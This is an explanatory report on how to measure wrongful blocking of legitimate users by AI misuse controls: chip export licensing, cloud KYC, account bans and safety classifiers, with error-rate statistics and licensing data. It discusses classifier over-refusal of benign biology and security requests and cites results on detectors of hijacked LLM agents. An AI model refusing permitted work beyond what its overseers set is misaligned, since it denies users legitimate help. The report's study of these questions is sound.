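# Measuring the cost of blocking legitimate users across layered AI misuse controls

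## The four layers of control and what counts as a wrongly blocked user

AI misuse controls are the rules, checks and filters that governments and companies use to try to keep people from doing serious harm with artificial intelligence, such as writing malware, designing a pathogen or training a military model on smuggled chips. They work at four layers. Governments license exports of advanced chips. Cloud companies, which rent out computing power, verify their customers' identities through know-your-customer (KYC) checks, a practice that comes from banking. AI developers publish usage policies and close the accounts of customers who break them. And when someone sends a request to a model, the model may refuse it, or a *safety classifier*, a smaller AI system that screens the model's inputs and outputs, may block it.

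All four layers also block people who meant no harm. These people are hard to count, partly because each layer screens something different (a shipment, a customer, an account, or a single request) and because reasonable people disagree about which blocks were wrong.

An invented firm makes the differences easier to see. It has twelve employees and an office near Kuala Lumpur, it opened in 2024, and it designs antiviral drugs. It owns no servers. It rents computing power from a Malaysian data center and pays for access to Claude, the model family of the US developer Anthropic. An early investor who lives in Shenzhen owns 30 percent of it. Nobody there intends any harm. (The firm is fictional but the rules are real, though one of them is only a proposal.)

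### Four decisions about one firm

The biotechnology firm has no part in the first decision that affects it, which is whether its data center can buy servers with advanced chips. Since November 2026, such chips have needed a US license to go to Malaysia unless the receiving company or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in the United States, under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). The Bureau (BIS) is the US Department of Commerce office that runs export controls. The exporter applies, BIS decides, and the Departments of Defense, Energy and State may review any application. Under BIS's *Part 750*, the regulation on license processing, officials weigh the item, its end use, the reliability of each party to the deal and any intelligence they have. They judge the shipment, because a license covers particular goods going to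 particular parties for a stated purpose. The biotechnology firm appears in the file, if at all, as one of the data center's customers. If BIS refuses, the firm finds that its data center has less capacity to rent, and it will probably never learn why.

BIS has nine days to act on an application or pass it to the other agencies, which then have 30 days to recommend approval or denial. An agency that misses the deadline is treated as having no objection. The whole process has a 90-day limit, but the clock can stop for several reasons, including questions to the applicant and pre-license checks, in which US officials establish who the buyer is and whether it is reliable. Officials also consider whether the buyer's government prevented such a check, so an honest data center can do worse because of its location.

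To refuse an application, BIS first sends the applicant a letter of intent to deny, explaining its reasons as far as secrecy permits and listing any changes that would let it reconsider. The applicant has 20 days to respond, and the denial becomes final on the 45th day unless BIS reverses its decision. The applicant then has another 45 days to appeal to the Under Secretary who heads the Bureau. The Under Secretary's decision is final under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Part 756*. The denial remains in effect during the appeal unless the Under Secretary grants a stay.

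Some blocking at this layer never reaches a government official, because sellers screen buyers themselves. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Industry Guidance to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) gives them a list of red flags, including a customer who received no advanced chips before October 2022, when the US controls began, and a company with little or no presence online. It also advises sellers to check the date of incorporation, giving "after October 2022" as an example of a date to notice. Smugglers' shell companies fit this description, but so does nearly every honest data-center start-up of the past four years. A red flag is a reason to ask more questions and does not prohibit the sale. But a seller with other buyers waiting may find it simpler to turn the customer away, and that refusal will not appear in any license record.

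At the cloud layer, checks apply to the firm itself. The most detailed US scheme is a proposal, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024). It would require US cloud providers and foreign resellers of their services to collect each customer's name, address, source of payment, email addresses, telephone numbers and IP addresses, and to verify the identity of foreign customers. AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, a database entry based on a March 2025 copy of the rule, lists it as not enacted. Even without that rule, the firm's Malaysian provider has reasons to ask questions. The November 2026 chip rule requires data centers to investigate their customers' ownership, and the 2025 guidance treats it as a red flag when a cloud company can't affirm that none of its users is headquartered in China.

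At this layer, the provider decides whom to block, and it judges each customer together with the people behind it. The 2024 proposal would extend the check to every individual who exercises substantial control over a customer or owns at least 25 percent of it, which would include the investor in Shenzhen. The provider knows who pays and where they log in from, but much less about what they compute. For a customer who fails the check, the main remedy is to send better documents before the provider closes the account. Under the proposal, providers would have to tell the Department of Commerce when they will close each unverified foreign account and how they will keep the same people from opening new ones.

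Two features of the proposal affect who gets blocked. Providers would not have to verify US customers unless a foreign owner joins the account or someone resells it abroad, so an identical firm in Boston would skip the check. The Secretary of Commerce could also prohibit or restrict accounts for foreign persons in an entire country, on finding that a significant number of people there use US cloud services for malicious cyber activity. The firm could then lose its servers because of what other people did. Allison and Triolo (2024), in *Know-Your-Customer Is Coming for the Cloud*, expected other governments to be wary of a US power to cut off cloud customers "without a clear understanding of how such decisions would be made."

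The AI developer makes the third decision. Its staff, with the help of automated monitoring, judge whether an account has broken the usage policy. Unlike the license officer and the cloud provider, they have a record of what the customer asked for over weeks or months, which should make them more accurate. The record can also mislead them, because a legitimate research project can produce a long run of questions about how viruses enter cells, and that pattern may look suspicious. The decision applies to the whole account, so if the firm's chemists share one, they can all lose access because of one person's prompts. If the developer closes the account, the customer can appeal to the developer.

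The last decision takes a moment and is repeated for every message. According to *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, a help page on Claude Fable 5 and 5.1, classifiers check every request along with everything else the model reads, including files, search results and stored memory. A paper that a chemist uploads can therefore trigger a block even if the question about it is harmless. Anthropic sets the boundaries, and the classifier applies them automatically. The model's own training is a separate safeguard, so the model can still refuse a request that passes the classifier.

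The classifier mainly lacks information about the person. Anthropic makes this point about security work, where the same break-in can be a crime or a paid test, depending on who does it and with whose permission. A license officer has nearly the opposite problem, with a file on the parties but only their word for how they will use the chips.

Reversal is quick and informal at this layer. The user can edit the message and try again, or report the block as a mistake. People who do defensive security work can apply to a Cyber Verification Program, which covers Anthropic's less capable Opus models. For biologists, Anthropic says only that it plans to consider ways of opening up access. This is a problem for the firm because Anthropic regards drug design as dual-use, meaning it could help or harm, and the classifiers block a large fraction of dual-use biology questions. Anthropic does not currently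 recommend Fable 5 or 5.1 for professional biology research.

### Mistakes, margins and broad rules

A false positive is a block, delay or downgrade applied to someone whose use the control was not meant to stop. This definition is hard to apply because it depends on the intent behind the control.

Sometimes a block misapplies the rule. A license officer confuses the data center with a blacklisted company at a similar address, or a malware classifier stops a student who is fixing a sorting function. Nobody defends these blocks, and better data or a better classifier would prevent them.

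Developers knowingly accept some other blocks of harmless users. A classifier in effect scores each request, and the developer picks the score at which it blocks. Harmful requests often look much like harmless ones, so a developer that wants to miss very few of them has to set a threshold that also blocks requests that are very likely benign. These requests make up the *safety margin*. Anthropic made this margin larger for Fable 5 than for its earlier models, so that a request "has to look very clearly safe" to get through. The classifier is working as intended when it blocks a harmless user inside the margin, but Anthropic still calls blocked benign prompts false positives.

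Officials can also correctly apply rules that are arguably too broad. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) confirms that exporters need a license to send advanced chips to any company whose ultimate parent is headquartered in China or another arms-embargoed country, wherever the company itself is. A Chinese-owned maker of hospital software in Penang falls under this rule whatever it does with the chips. An officer who holds up its order is applying the rule correctly, so if the order should have gone through, the fault is in the rule. Defenders of the rule would reply that ownership matters because a parent company can tell its subsidiary what to do with the hardware. Auditing individual decisions can't settle this disagreement, because it is about policy.

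The appeal system for licenses makes the same distinction. A company can appeal a denial, but under Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) regulations it cannot appeal the issuing of a regulation or a decision to keep it on the Entity List, the main US trade blacklist. Someone who objects to the rule itself can petition BIS at any time. For the November 2026 rule, they can also send comments until January 19, 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The overturn rate, the share of appeals that end with the block reversed, therefore mostly measures mistakes in applying the rule, and a licensing office with an overturn rate of zero could still be turning away many harmless buyers.

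Anthropic's cybersecurity safeguards for Fable 5 include all of these cases. Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests into four categories and publishes the activities in each. The example requests below come from those activities.

| Category | Example request | Intended treatment on Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Write ransomware that locks a company's files until it pays | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Gain administrator rights on a client's server during a penetration test, a break-in that the client has ordered | Block until Anthropic can better limit access to known good actors |
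| Low-risk dual use | List the services that a company's public web servers expose | Allow many, but block a large fraction as a safety margin |
| Benign | Search last night's firewall logs for signs of an intruder | Allow; any block is probably a false positive |

The number of legitimate requests these classifiers block on a given day depends on which categories are counted. Counting only the benign category gives the smallest figure, and adding the harmless requests from the low-risk category makes it larger. A professional penetration tester would also include the high-risk category, since Anthropic agrees that such work is part of security professionals' daily routine and blocks it because it can't yet tell them from attackers. The prohibited category also covers some legitimate work, since it includes ways of hiding from antivirus software that defenders regularly use to test their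 own systems. Anthropic blocks these because it thinks attackers would gain far more from them than defenders would.

The boundaries also change over time. Searching for a software vulnerability counts as low-risk if other tools or widely available models could find the same flaw, and as high-risk if they could not. The right category for a request therefore depends partly on how capable other companies' models are at the time. A user cannot reliably know this in advance, and can hardly know how hard a flaw is to find before finding it.

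Biology shows how much the choice of definition can matter. As noted above, Anthropic describes its safeguards as intentionally broad and advises drug developers against using the model. It also reports that biology was among the categories with its lowest false positive rates as of September 2026. These statements can both be true if an honest chemist's blocked question about drug design doesn't count as a false positive because the classifier was meant to block drug design. The Malaysian firm could then have many requests blocked without adding to the false positive rate. The statements could also both be true if the rate is a share of all traffic and few people ask about biology, but Anthropic does not give the denominator.

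When measuring what legitimate users lose, it is better to judge a block by the control's purpose, preventing some kind of harm, than by the wording of the rule or the setting of the classifier. A blocked firm loses the same week of work whether a clerk misread its file, a developer widened a classifier's safety margin or a ministry restricted its whole country. An engineer who wants to improve a classifier needs a narrower count that includes only the cases where the rule was misapplied. Judging by purpose requires knowing what the blocked person intended, and usually nobody does, so the false-positive rate (the share of all legitimate users, accounts or requests that a control blocks) has to be estimated indirectly.

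### What a block looks like from the other side

A denial is the easiest block to recognize, because BIS refuses the license or the conversation with the model stops. Delay is harder to recognize. BIS can return an application *without action* if the application has a serious deficiency that BIS cannot correct, and an applicant who files again starts over at day zero, even though BIS never formally refused the license. A data center that needed its servers in spring and gets them in autumn may have lost its customers by then, possibly including the drug firm.

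Fallback is the newest form. When a classifier blocks a request to Fable 5 or 5.1 in Anthropic's own apps, the app by default sends it to a less capable model, which is Opus 5 for biology and chemistry and Opus 4.8 for offensive cybersecurity. The user sees a notice, and the conversation stays on the weaker model until the user switches back. Switching back may not help, because the original request is still in the conversation and can set off the classifier again. Companies that connect to Claude through its API get no fallback unless they set it up, so their users may just get a refusal. The firm's chemist does get an answer through fallback, and it may be a perfectly good one. The harm, if there is any, is the difference between the two models on that question. That difference is probably nothing for a routine summary, but for a hard problem in molecular design it could be the whole reason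 the firm was paying for the better model. The billing adds a small grievance, because Anthropic charges for biology requests that its classifiers block before the model produces any output, and charges separately for the answer from Opus. Anthropic says it charges for blocked requests to disrupt coordinated attacks on its safeguards.

Losing an account is much worse than having a request refused, because the user loses the harmless uses along with the suspicious ones. These might include drafting grant applications, translating emails, and writing code to plot a firm's data. Wrongly blocking one account can do more harm than hundreds of wrong refusals, so it makes little sense to count all blocks equally.

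Finally, some people never apply. The data center's manager hears that licenses for Malaysia are slow and doesn't order the chips. The investor in Shenzhen would rather not send a cloud company a copy of a passport, so the firm rents older hardware from a provider that doesn't ask for one. The chemist reads that Anthropic does not recommend the model for drug development and doesn't sign up. None of them appears in a denial count, a ban statistic or a classifier log. Their absence also makes the other numbers difficult to interpret, because a fall in denials could mean that the control has become more accurate or that the people it used to turn away have stopped applying.

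## Estimating error rates when users' intentions are unknown

Suppose an AI developer has 1,000,000 accounts, 100 of which belong to people planning serious misuse. Its monitoring catches 99 percent of the malicious accounts and wrongly closes 0.1 percent of the legitimate ones. These invented numbers make the standard error rates easy to define.

| | Legitimate accounts | Malicious accounts | Total |
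|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked | 1,000 (false positives) | 99 (true positives) | 1,099 |
| Allowed | 998,900 (true negatives) | 1 (false negative) | 998,901 |
| Total | 999,900 | 100 | 1,000,000 |

- The *false-positive rate*, as before, is a share of legitimate accounts: 1,000 out of 999,900, or 0.1 percent.
- The *false discovery proportion* is the share of blocks that fall on legitimate accounts. Here it is 1,000 out of 1,099, or 91 percent. Engineers often report the complement, *precision*, which is 9 percent.
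- *Sensitivity* is the share of malicious accounts that the control blocks, here 99 percent.
- *Youden's J* is sensitivity minus the false-positive rate, here 0.989. A perfect control scores 1, and a control that blocks at random scores 0.

People often confuse the false-positive rate with the false discovery proportion, because both count the same 1,000 wrongly closed accounts and only the denominators differ. The developer could truthfully say that it wrongly closes one legitimate account in a thousand. A critic could truthfully say that nine in ten closures are mistakes. Meta gave figures of both kinds for Facebook and Instagram in its *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025): it wrongly removed less than 0.1 percent of all content, and about one removal in ten was wrong. (Strictly, the first figure is a share of all content and not of legitimate content, but when violations are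 rare the two are almost equal.)

### Why most blocks can be wrong

The 91 percent is so high because of the *base rate*, the share of all accounts that are in fact malicious. If the base rate is π, then

false discovery proportion = FPR × (1 − π) / [FPR × (1 − π) + sensitivity × π]

where FPR is the false-positive rate. If 10,000 of the million accounts were malicious instead of 100, the same monitoring would make 9,900 correct closures and 990 wrong ones, and the false discovery proportion would fall to 9 percent. On a test set in which half the accounts are malicious, it would be 0.1 percent. Youden's J is 0.989 in all three cases, so it gives no warning.

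*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) points out that benchmarks contain far more misuse than real traffic does, so precision measured on them is a poor guide to precision in deployment. Axelsson (1999) addressed the same problem in network intrusion detection, arguing that false alarms are the limiting factor and that a useful system might need a false-positive rate of about 1 in 100,000.

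*What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) examines software that tries to detect when an attacker has taken over an AI agent. One detector ranked a random attack above a random non-attack 88 percent of the time. But when attacks made up 2 percent of cases and the threshold was set to catch about 80 percent of them, it raised 12.2 false alerts for every true one. The result also depended on which harmless cases were in the test. Precision, the share of alerts that were real attacks, was 11.7 percent when all the harmless cases were ordinary and 3.9 percent when they were all *hard negatives*, cases that are difficult to tell from attacks. Reports of precision should therefore state both the base rate and the mix of harmless cases.

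One response is to wait for more evidence before acting, as *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* proposes for suspected hackers. A flagged account in the example has a 9 percent chance of being malicious. If a second flag were independent of the first, the chance would rise to about 99 percent. But flags on the same account are rarely independent. An honest virologist who sets off the filter on Monday will probably ask about the same virus on Tuesday and set it off again. Waiting also gives a real attacker more time.

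A false-positive rate per request can't be compared with one per account. If a filter wrongly blocks 0.1 percent of legitimate requests and its errors are independent, it will block about 63 percent of honest users at least once when each sends 1,000 requests.

### When is a wrong block worth it?

A control can be worth having even if most of its blocks are wrong, if the harm it prevents is serious enough. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) sets out the principle of choosing the decision with the lowest expected cost. Let p be the probability that a user is malicious, C_FP the cost of blocking a legitimate user, and C_FN the cost of letting a malicious one through. Assume that correct decisions cost nothing.

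Blocking is a mistake only if the user is legitimate, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × C_FP. Allowing is a mistake only if the user is malicious, so its expected cost is p × C_FN. Blocking is therefore cheaper when

p × C_FN > (1 − p) × C_FP

which rearranges to the threshold that *Misclassification cost-sensitive ensemble learning* (2020) also derives:

p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

If missing a malicious user is as bad as blocking a legitimate one, the rule is to block anyone who is more likely than not to be malicious. In the account example, a flagged account has a 9 percent chance of being malicious, so closing all 1,099 accounts is justified if missing a malicious user is more than about ten times as bad as wrongly closing an account. Most people would probably accept that ratio if the malicious users were planning ransomware attacks on hospitals.

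Catastrophic harms make the threshold for blocking very low. If a wrongly refused request costs a researcher $50 of time and a successful biological attack costs $10 billion, the rule is to block any request with more than a 1 in 200 million chance of leading to the attack. This is because 200 million wrong refusals at $50 each also cost $10 billion.

Anthropic uses similar reasoning in its guidance for Claude. Because Claude usually can't verify what users say about themselves, Anthropic asks it to imagine 1,000 different people sending the same message and to choose the best response to all of them. Some tasks are dangerous enough that Claude should decline them even if only one user in a thousand, or one in a million, could use them to hurt others. Declining at one in a million implies that the harm is roughly a million times worse than a wrong refusal. Claude can help with other tasks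 even if most of the people asking intend harm, because the possible harm is small or the benefit to everyone else is large.

Both costs are guesses, and *A New Strategy of Cost-Free Learning in the Class Imbalance Problem* (2013) notes that nobody can derive a proper threshold without a reasonable figure for the cost. The $10 billion above is especially doubtful, because C_FN should include only the harm that the block prevents. An attacker may get the answer from another model, or may fail in the laboratory even with it. C_FN therefore depends on how much the model's answer raises the chance of a successful attack, which is very hard to measure. If the increase is only 1 in 10,000, C_FN falls to $1 million and the threshold rises by a factor of 10,000, to about 1 in 20,000.

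C_FP is also uncertain, and it varies across users and questions. Elkan (2001) observed in *How to deal with the case when one class is rare?* that in many applications both the costs and the probabilities differ between cases and have to be estimated. For very rare misuse, p cannot be estimated in practice, because checking a classifier's estimate of "1 in 200 million" would take hundreds of millions of requests with known intentions.

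The rule is still useful in reverse, because every threshold implies a cost ratio. A developer that blocks at a 1 percent probability of misuse is treating a missed attacker as 99 times as bad as a blocked customer. Often nobody has chosen that ratio. According to *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, the number of flagged cases that human reviewers can handle determines the threshold in practice.

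### The outcomes nobody sees

To fill in the two-by-two table, someone has to find out which users were malicious. Two kinds of missing data get in the way.

Statisticians call one of them *selective labels*, in which the decision determines whose outcome is observed. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, gives an example from consulting for a small-loans company that wanted to automate its decisions. If the software would have refused a loan that an officer had approved, the company could look up whether the borrower repaid. But it had no repayment record for loans the software would have approved and the officer had refused, because those loans were never made.

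A developer that wants to loosen its filter is in the second position, because it needs to know about the requests it has been blocking. A licensing office can inspect chips it allowed to ship, but it can't check how a refused buyer would have used them. The two kinds of mistake also hurt different people. D'Amour notes that a lender can see bad loans and loses money on them, but it can't see wrong refusals, which mostly hurt the applicant.

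Standard statistical corrections don't help much here. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) gets exact estimates only by assuming, among other things, *strict overlap*, meaning every kind of case has some chance of being allowed. A filter that blocks everything above a fixed score violates this assumption. A randomized trial of two live systems could measure the difference between their errors, as D'Amour explains, if someone observes what happens to the people each system allows. A developer might try this with low-risk security questions, but it could hardly release a random sample of blocked pathogen questions.

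Without a trial, an analyst can still calculate bounds by assuming the best and the worst about the unseen cases. For the 1,099 closed accounts, the false discovery proportion could be anything from 0 to 100 percent. But the false-positive rate can't be above about 0.11 percent, even if every closure was wrong. This limit is fairly tight for any control that blocks very little, even when users' intentions are completely unknown.

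The other kind of missing data is *partial verification*. In medicine, it arises because doctors mostly order the definitive test for patients with abnormal screening results. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* (Cronin and Vickers, 2008) gives a hypothetical example with 500 patients. Of the 100 with abnormal scans, 75 have a biopsy and 50 of those have cancer. Of the 400 with normal scans, 40 have a biopsy and 5 of those have cancer. Counting only the biopsied patients gives a sensitivity of 91 percent and a false-positive rate of 42 percent. The usual correction assumes that patients without biopsies resemble biopsied patients with the same scan result. It lowers sensitivity to 57 percent and the false-positive rate to 9 percent.

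The false discovery proportion doesn't change, however. It is one third before and after the correction, because it depends only on patients with abnormal scans. This is good news for anyone studying wrongful blocks. When misuse is rare, almost everyone is legitimate, so

false-positive rate ≈ false discovery proportion × share of all users blocked

In the account example, that is 91 percent of 0.11 percent, or 0.1 percent. An analyst who can check a fair sample of the blocks therefore doesn't need to know how many attackers got through.

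Estimating sensitivity, and with it Youden's J, does require finding the attackers who got through, which is much harder. Cronin and Vickers show that the corrected sensitivity in their example rises from 77 to 87 percent if the biopsies find one missed cancer instead of two. Misuse is far rarer than the cancer in their example. If the developer investigated 10,000 of its allowed accounts at random, it would have about a 1 percent chance of finding the one attacker it had missed. It would estimate its sensitivity at 100 percent if it found nobody and at about 50 percent if it found the attacker.

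### Appeals and audits

Appeals are the easiest source of evidence about wrong blocks, because the blocked users bring the cases themselves. They require users who know they were blocked, a place to complain, and a reviewer with better information than whoever made the first decision. But the people who appeal are not a random sample. A company that depends on its account will appeal, while a student may switch to a competitor. *A recent survey on instance-dependent positive and unlabeled learning* describes the same problem in medical records, because sick people's decisions to see a doctor depend on money and on how bad their symptoms are.

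The overturn rate can therefore be far from the false discovery proportion. Suppose 200 of the 1,000 honest users in the example appeal, along with 50 of the 99 malicious ones, and the reviewer reinstates half of the honest users who appeal and none of the malicious ones. The overturn rate is 100 out of 250, or 40 percent, although 91 percent of the closures were wrong. Dividing the 100 reversals by all 1,099 closures gives 9 percent, which is a safe minimum for the false discovery proportion as long as reviewers rarely reinstate attackers.

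An audit avoids this self-selection by reviewing a random sample of blocks again, whether or not anyone complained. *Precision* (2025) describes how Meta does this with removed posts. Reviewers relabel a sample of removals, sometimes with two people per item and a third to break ties, and Meta reports the result with a 95 percent confidence range. Its latest *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) says precision averaged around 91 percent on Facebook and 92 percent on Instagram at the end of the first half of 2026.

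An audit needs enough cases of each type. Facebook removes hundreds of millions of spam posts a quarter but fewer than 10 million posts for violence and incitement, so an overall average would mostly reflect spam. Meta explains in *False Positive Volume* (2025) that it therefore estimates precision separately for each type of violation before adding up the wrong removals. An AI developer that pooled biology blocks with spam accounts would learn very little about how often it wrongly blocks biologists. A small quarterly sample could also easily miss a short spike in errors. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) mentions a bug that more than doubled its false positives for a very brief period.

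An audit also depends on accurate labels. In the same report, Meta says that nudity on Instagram appeared to increase partly because it had changed how it trained its reviewers. Reviewers can at least see nudity in a post, but a person who reviews the drug firm's question about how a virus enters cells has the same text that the classifier had, and still doesn't know who sent it or why. Reviewers who check blocks against the written policy will also count every block in the safety margin as correct. A better audit would contact a sample of blocked customers and ask for evidence of who they are, though some would not reply and the most capable attackers might have convincing documents.

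### Silent runs on live traffic

A developer can run a new filter on real traffic without letting it block anything, and record what it would have blocked. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of this kind at Anthropic from December 1, 2025 to January 1, 2026. The filter, which was for questions related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, flagged 0.05 percent of requests to Claude Sonnet 4.5.

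This figure counts all flags, right or wrong. It is an upper limit on the false-positive rate across all traffic, because wrong blocks can't outnumber blocks. It can't be used to estimate the false discovery proportion until someone reviews the flagged conversations. It is also an average over all users, so the rate could be much higher among biologists. Sharma, Tong and colleagues reported in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) that an earlier Anthropic filter raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points. That measure is slightly different, since requests the model would have refused anyway add to a flag rate but not to an increase in refusals.

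An advantage of a silent run over an audit of actual blocks is that the conversation continues after the flag. A reviewer can read the rest, and a question that looked alarming may turn out to be the start of a vaccine project. The developer has to be willing either to let flagged requests through or to keep an older filter in place during the test, in which case the sample excludes whatever that filter stops.

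The larger bias is that users don't react to a filter they don't know about. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) studies decision-makers who see outcomes only for the people they accept, while the population changes in response to the published rule. When a silent filter goes live, attackers will similarly disguise their requests, and honest users will reword theirs or leave. A month of silent running can't measure these reactions, and it also misses people who had already given up on the product.

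### Prompts with known answers

Researchers can also write the requests themselves. If they know that every prompt is harmless, then every refusal is a false positive, and they don't need a base rate or a guess about anyone's intentions. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) describes two such sets: XSTest, with 250 handwritten safe prompts, and OR-Bench, with 80,000 prompts.

Benchmarks of harmless prompts usually consist of ones that look dangerous, because a filter would pass nearly all ordinary prompts. Suppose a filter wrongly blocks 10 percent of the harmless prompts that look dangerous and 0.01 percent of the rest, and the dangerous-looking ones make up one legitimate request in a thousand. The error rate on the benchmark is 10 percent, while the rate across all legitimate traffic is about 0.02 percent. Both figures are useful, because half of the wrong blocks fall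 on that one request in a thousand, and the same few people may be sending most of those requests. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), from Google, gives separate false-positive rates for prompts likely to trigger the filter needlessly, for hard negatives and for random long conversations. To estimate how many users are affected from such rates, a developer also has to know how common each kind of request is, and outsiders don't have that information.

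Matched prompts change one feature at a time. Weidener and colleagues wrote 47 sets of three protein-design requests. Each set keeps the task the same but changes the target protein, for example from a human receptor to a tuberculosis protein to a bacterial toxin. If a model helps with the receptor but refuses the toxin, the task's difficulty or style is unlikely to be the reason.

Weidener and colleagues compute Youden's J for each model by treating refusals in the safest group as false positives and refusals in the riskiest group as correct. But the riskiest prompts are still framed as legitimate research, so refusing them may well be wrong. A model that answered every question about human proteins and refused every vaccine researcher working on toxins would get a perfect J of 1. This version of J measures how well a model distinguishes between topics, but not how well it distinguishes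 attackers from scientists. Weidener and colleagues also wrote 15 prompts that openly seek harm and have no defensive or medical purpose. The refusal rate on those prompts is a better proxy for sensitivity, although 15 is a very small sample and real attackers are unlikely to be so open.

### Independent reviewers and user surveys

When nobody knows the right answer, researchers can give the same cases to several reviewers and compare their decisions. If two reviewers disagree on 20 percent of license applications, and each application has one right answer, their error rates must average at least 10 percent. The average is higher if they also make the same mistake on some applications.

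High agreement is therefore weaker evidence than it looks. In *RefusalBench*, three AI judges sorted responses into kinds of compliance and refusal. None of the judges was made by a company whose model it was judging. Their agreement was 0.887, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Even in the 257 cases where all three gave different labels, the disagreement was nearly always about the type of refusal. But they were judging whether a response was a refusal, which is much easier than judging whether the refusal was a mistake. *The path toward equal performance in medical machine learning* warns that biased labels can't be detected from observational data alone. If every license officer distrusts Chinese-owned firms, they will agree about the drug firm's data center, and their agreement won't show whether the distrust is justified.

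*Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova, 2018) proposes using agreement among experts to fill in some of the missing outcomes. This seems reasonable for medical diagnosis, where doctors get feedback from the patients they treat. It is riskier for misuse controls, because an officer who wrongly refuses a buyer almost never finds out. Comparing reviewers' decisions works better if they have different information, for instance if one has the request and another has a verified employment record.

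User surveys can reach people whom all the other methods miss, such as the manager who never ordered the chips or the chemist who never signed up. To do so, they need a list of potential users, because a list of current customers leaves out everyone who stayed away. Surveys can also measure delay, lost work and the effects of switching to a worse alternative. But respondents don't always know what happened to them. The drug firm may know that its servers arrived late without knowing that a license caused the delay. Malicious users will describe themselves as legitimate if they answer, and honest users may call a block unjustified when the rest of their industry would disagree.

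People who were blocked have more reason to reply to a survey about refusals. If a survey goes to 1,000 biologists, 100 answer, and 50 of those say that a model has refused legitimate work, the share among respondents is 50 percent. Even if every answer is accurate, the true share among the 1,000 could be anywhere from 5 to 95 percent, because the experiences of the other 900 are unknown.

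## License records and exporter surveys for AI chips

The evidence on chip licensing consists mainly of a few official totals and two surveys, each with 31 respondents. The official and survey figures appear to conflict. BIS says its reviews averaged 62 days in 2025, while more than half of the technology exporters in one survey said theirs averaged over 180 days.

### What happens to an application

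BIS reviews an application first and may then pass it to the Departments of Defense, Energy and State. If the agencies disagree, the case goes to an interagency Operating Committee and then, if necessary, to the Advisory Committee on Export Policy, according to *Delays and Uncertainty in the Export Licensing Process*, a survey report from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS). BIS must resolve the application or refer it to the president within 90 days.

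BIS can approve the application (sometimes with conditions), deny it, or return it without action. In practice, it can also leave the application pending, which gives the exporter no denial to appeal. Several of CSIS's respondents said that applications for certain countries, mainly China, seemed to stay at the final approval stage while staff waited for policy guidance from BIS leaders.

License applications may also go through a review step that the regulations don't mention. *AI Chip Export Drive Stalls Inside Commerce Department*, a Bloomberg story carried by TTNews and based on accounts from more than 20 unnamed people, reports that Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler has insisted on being able to review and veto nearly every license, which earlier heads of BIS rarely did. A person familiar with the Bureau's operations told Bloomberg that the administration had taken more control but that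 this had not caused a backlog. If the account is right, appeals are weaker evidence, because the Under Secretary also decides them and a low overturn rate would partly reflect his agreement with his own earlier decisions.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found in *Export Controls* (2025) that BIS did not give the other reviewing departments ready access to all the relevant information, which is spread across several classified and unclassified systems. Officials in those departments also said that BIS had sometimes removed license conditions without consulting them. BIS replied that those conditions were redundant or inconsistent with its standard terms. Missing information can lead reviewers to reject a legitimate buyer or approve an illegitimate one. Commerce agreed with GAO's recommendations, then said in December 2025 that it didn't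 plan to respond to them any further.

### The official totals

| Period | Applications processed | Average time | Share approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fiscal 2023 | Nearly 38,000 | 38 days | 85% |
| Calendar 2024 | Not given | 60 days | Not given |
| Calendar 2025 | About 30,500 | 62 days | Not given |

The 2024 and 2025 figures come from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) *Annual Report to Congress* for fiscal 2025, and the earlier ones come from TTNews. All of these figures cover everything BIS licenses, from firearms to fracking equipment to supercomputers, and BIS does not report AI chips separately.

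There seems to be no official license approval rate for any year after fiscal 2023. The fiscal 2025 report omits the rate, and the 2024 report was still missing in July 2026, when Senator Elizabeth Warren asked for that report in a letter (Senate Banking Committee, 2026). The most recent rate therefore predates the current administration and its chip rules.

The fiscal 2023 refusal rate is old, but it still puts an upper limit on wrong refusals. BIS did not approve about 5,700 applications that year, or 15 percent of those it processed. If nearly all the approved buyers were legitimate, the false-positive rate for refusals was at most about 15 percent. That limit is much looser than the 0.11 percent in the account example because licensing officers turn away a far larger share of the people they screen. The 15 percent includes both denials and applications returned without action, some of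 which the exporters presumably corrected, refiled and got approved.

The total delay is easier to calculate. The average application took 24 days longer in 2025 than in fiscal 2023. Across 30,500 applications, that comes to about 730,000 days of added waiting, or 2,000 years. This total includes delays on sales to buyers whom BIS was right to examine. It also counts a day's delay to a crate of rifle parts the same as a day's delay to a data center. I would not convert it to dollars without knowing what the shipments were worth.

 

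Most of the slowdown also came before the current administration. Of the 24 extra days, 22 were already in the 2024 average, and BIS says a 43-day government shutdown slowed reviews in late 2025. Taken at face value, these figures mean that the new leadership's closer scrutiny added almost no delay, even though TTNews reports that the Bureau has lost 19 percent of its staff since 2024. Exporters' accounts of licensing delays differ greatly from these figures.

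### Two surveys of 31 respondents

CSIS ran its survey from January to March 2026 through three trade associations for semiconductor and technology companies, asking for one response per company. Of the 31 respondents who gave substantive answers, 94 percent worked for firms with more than 500 employees.

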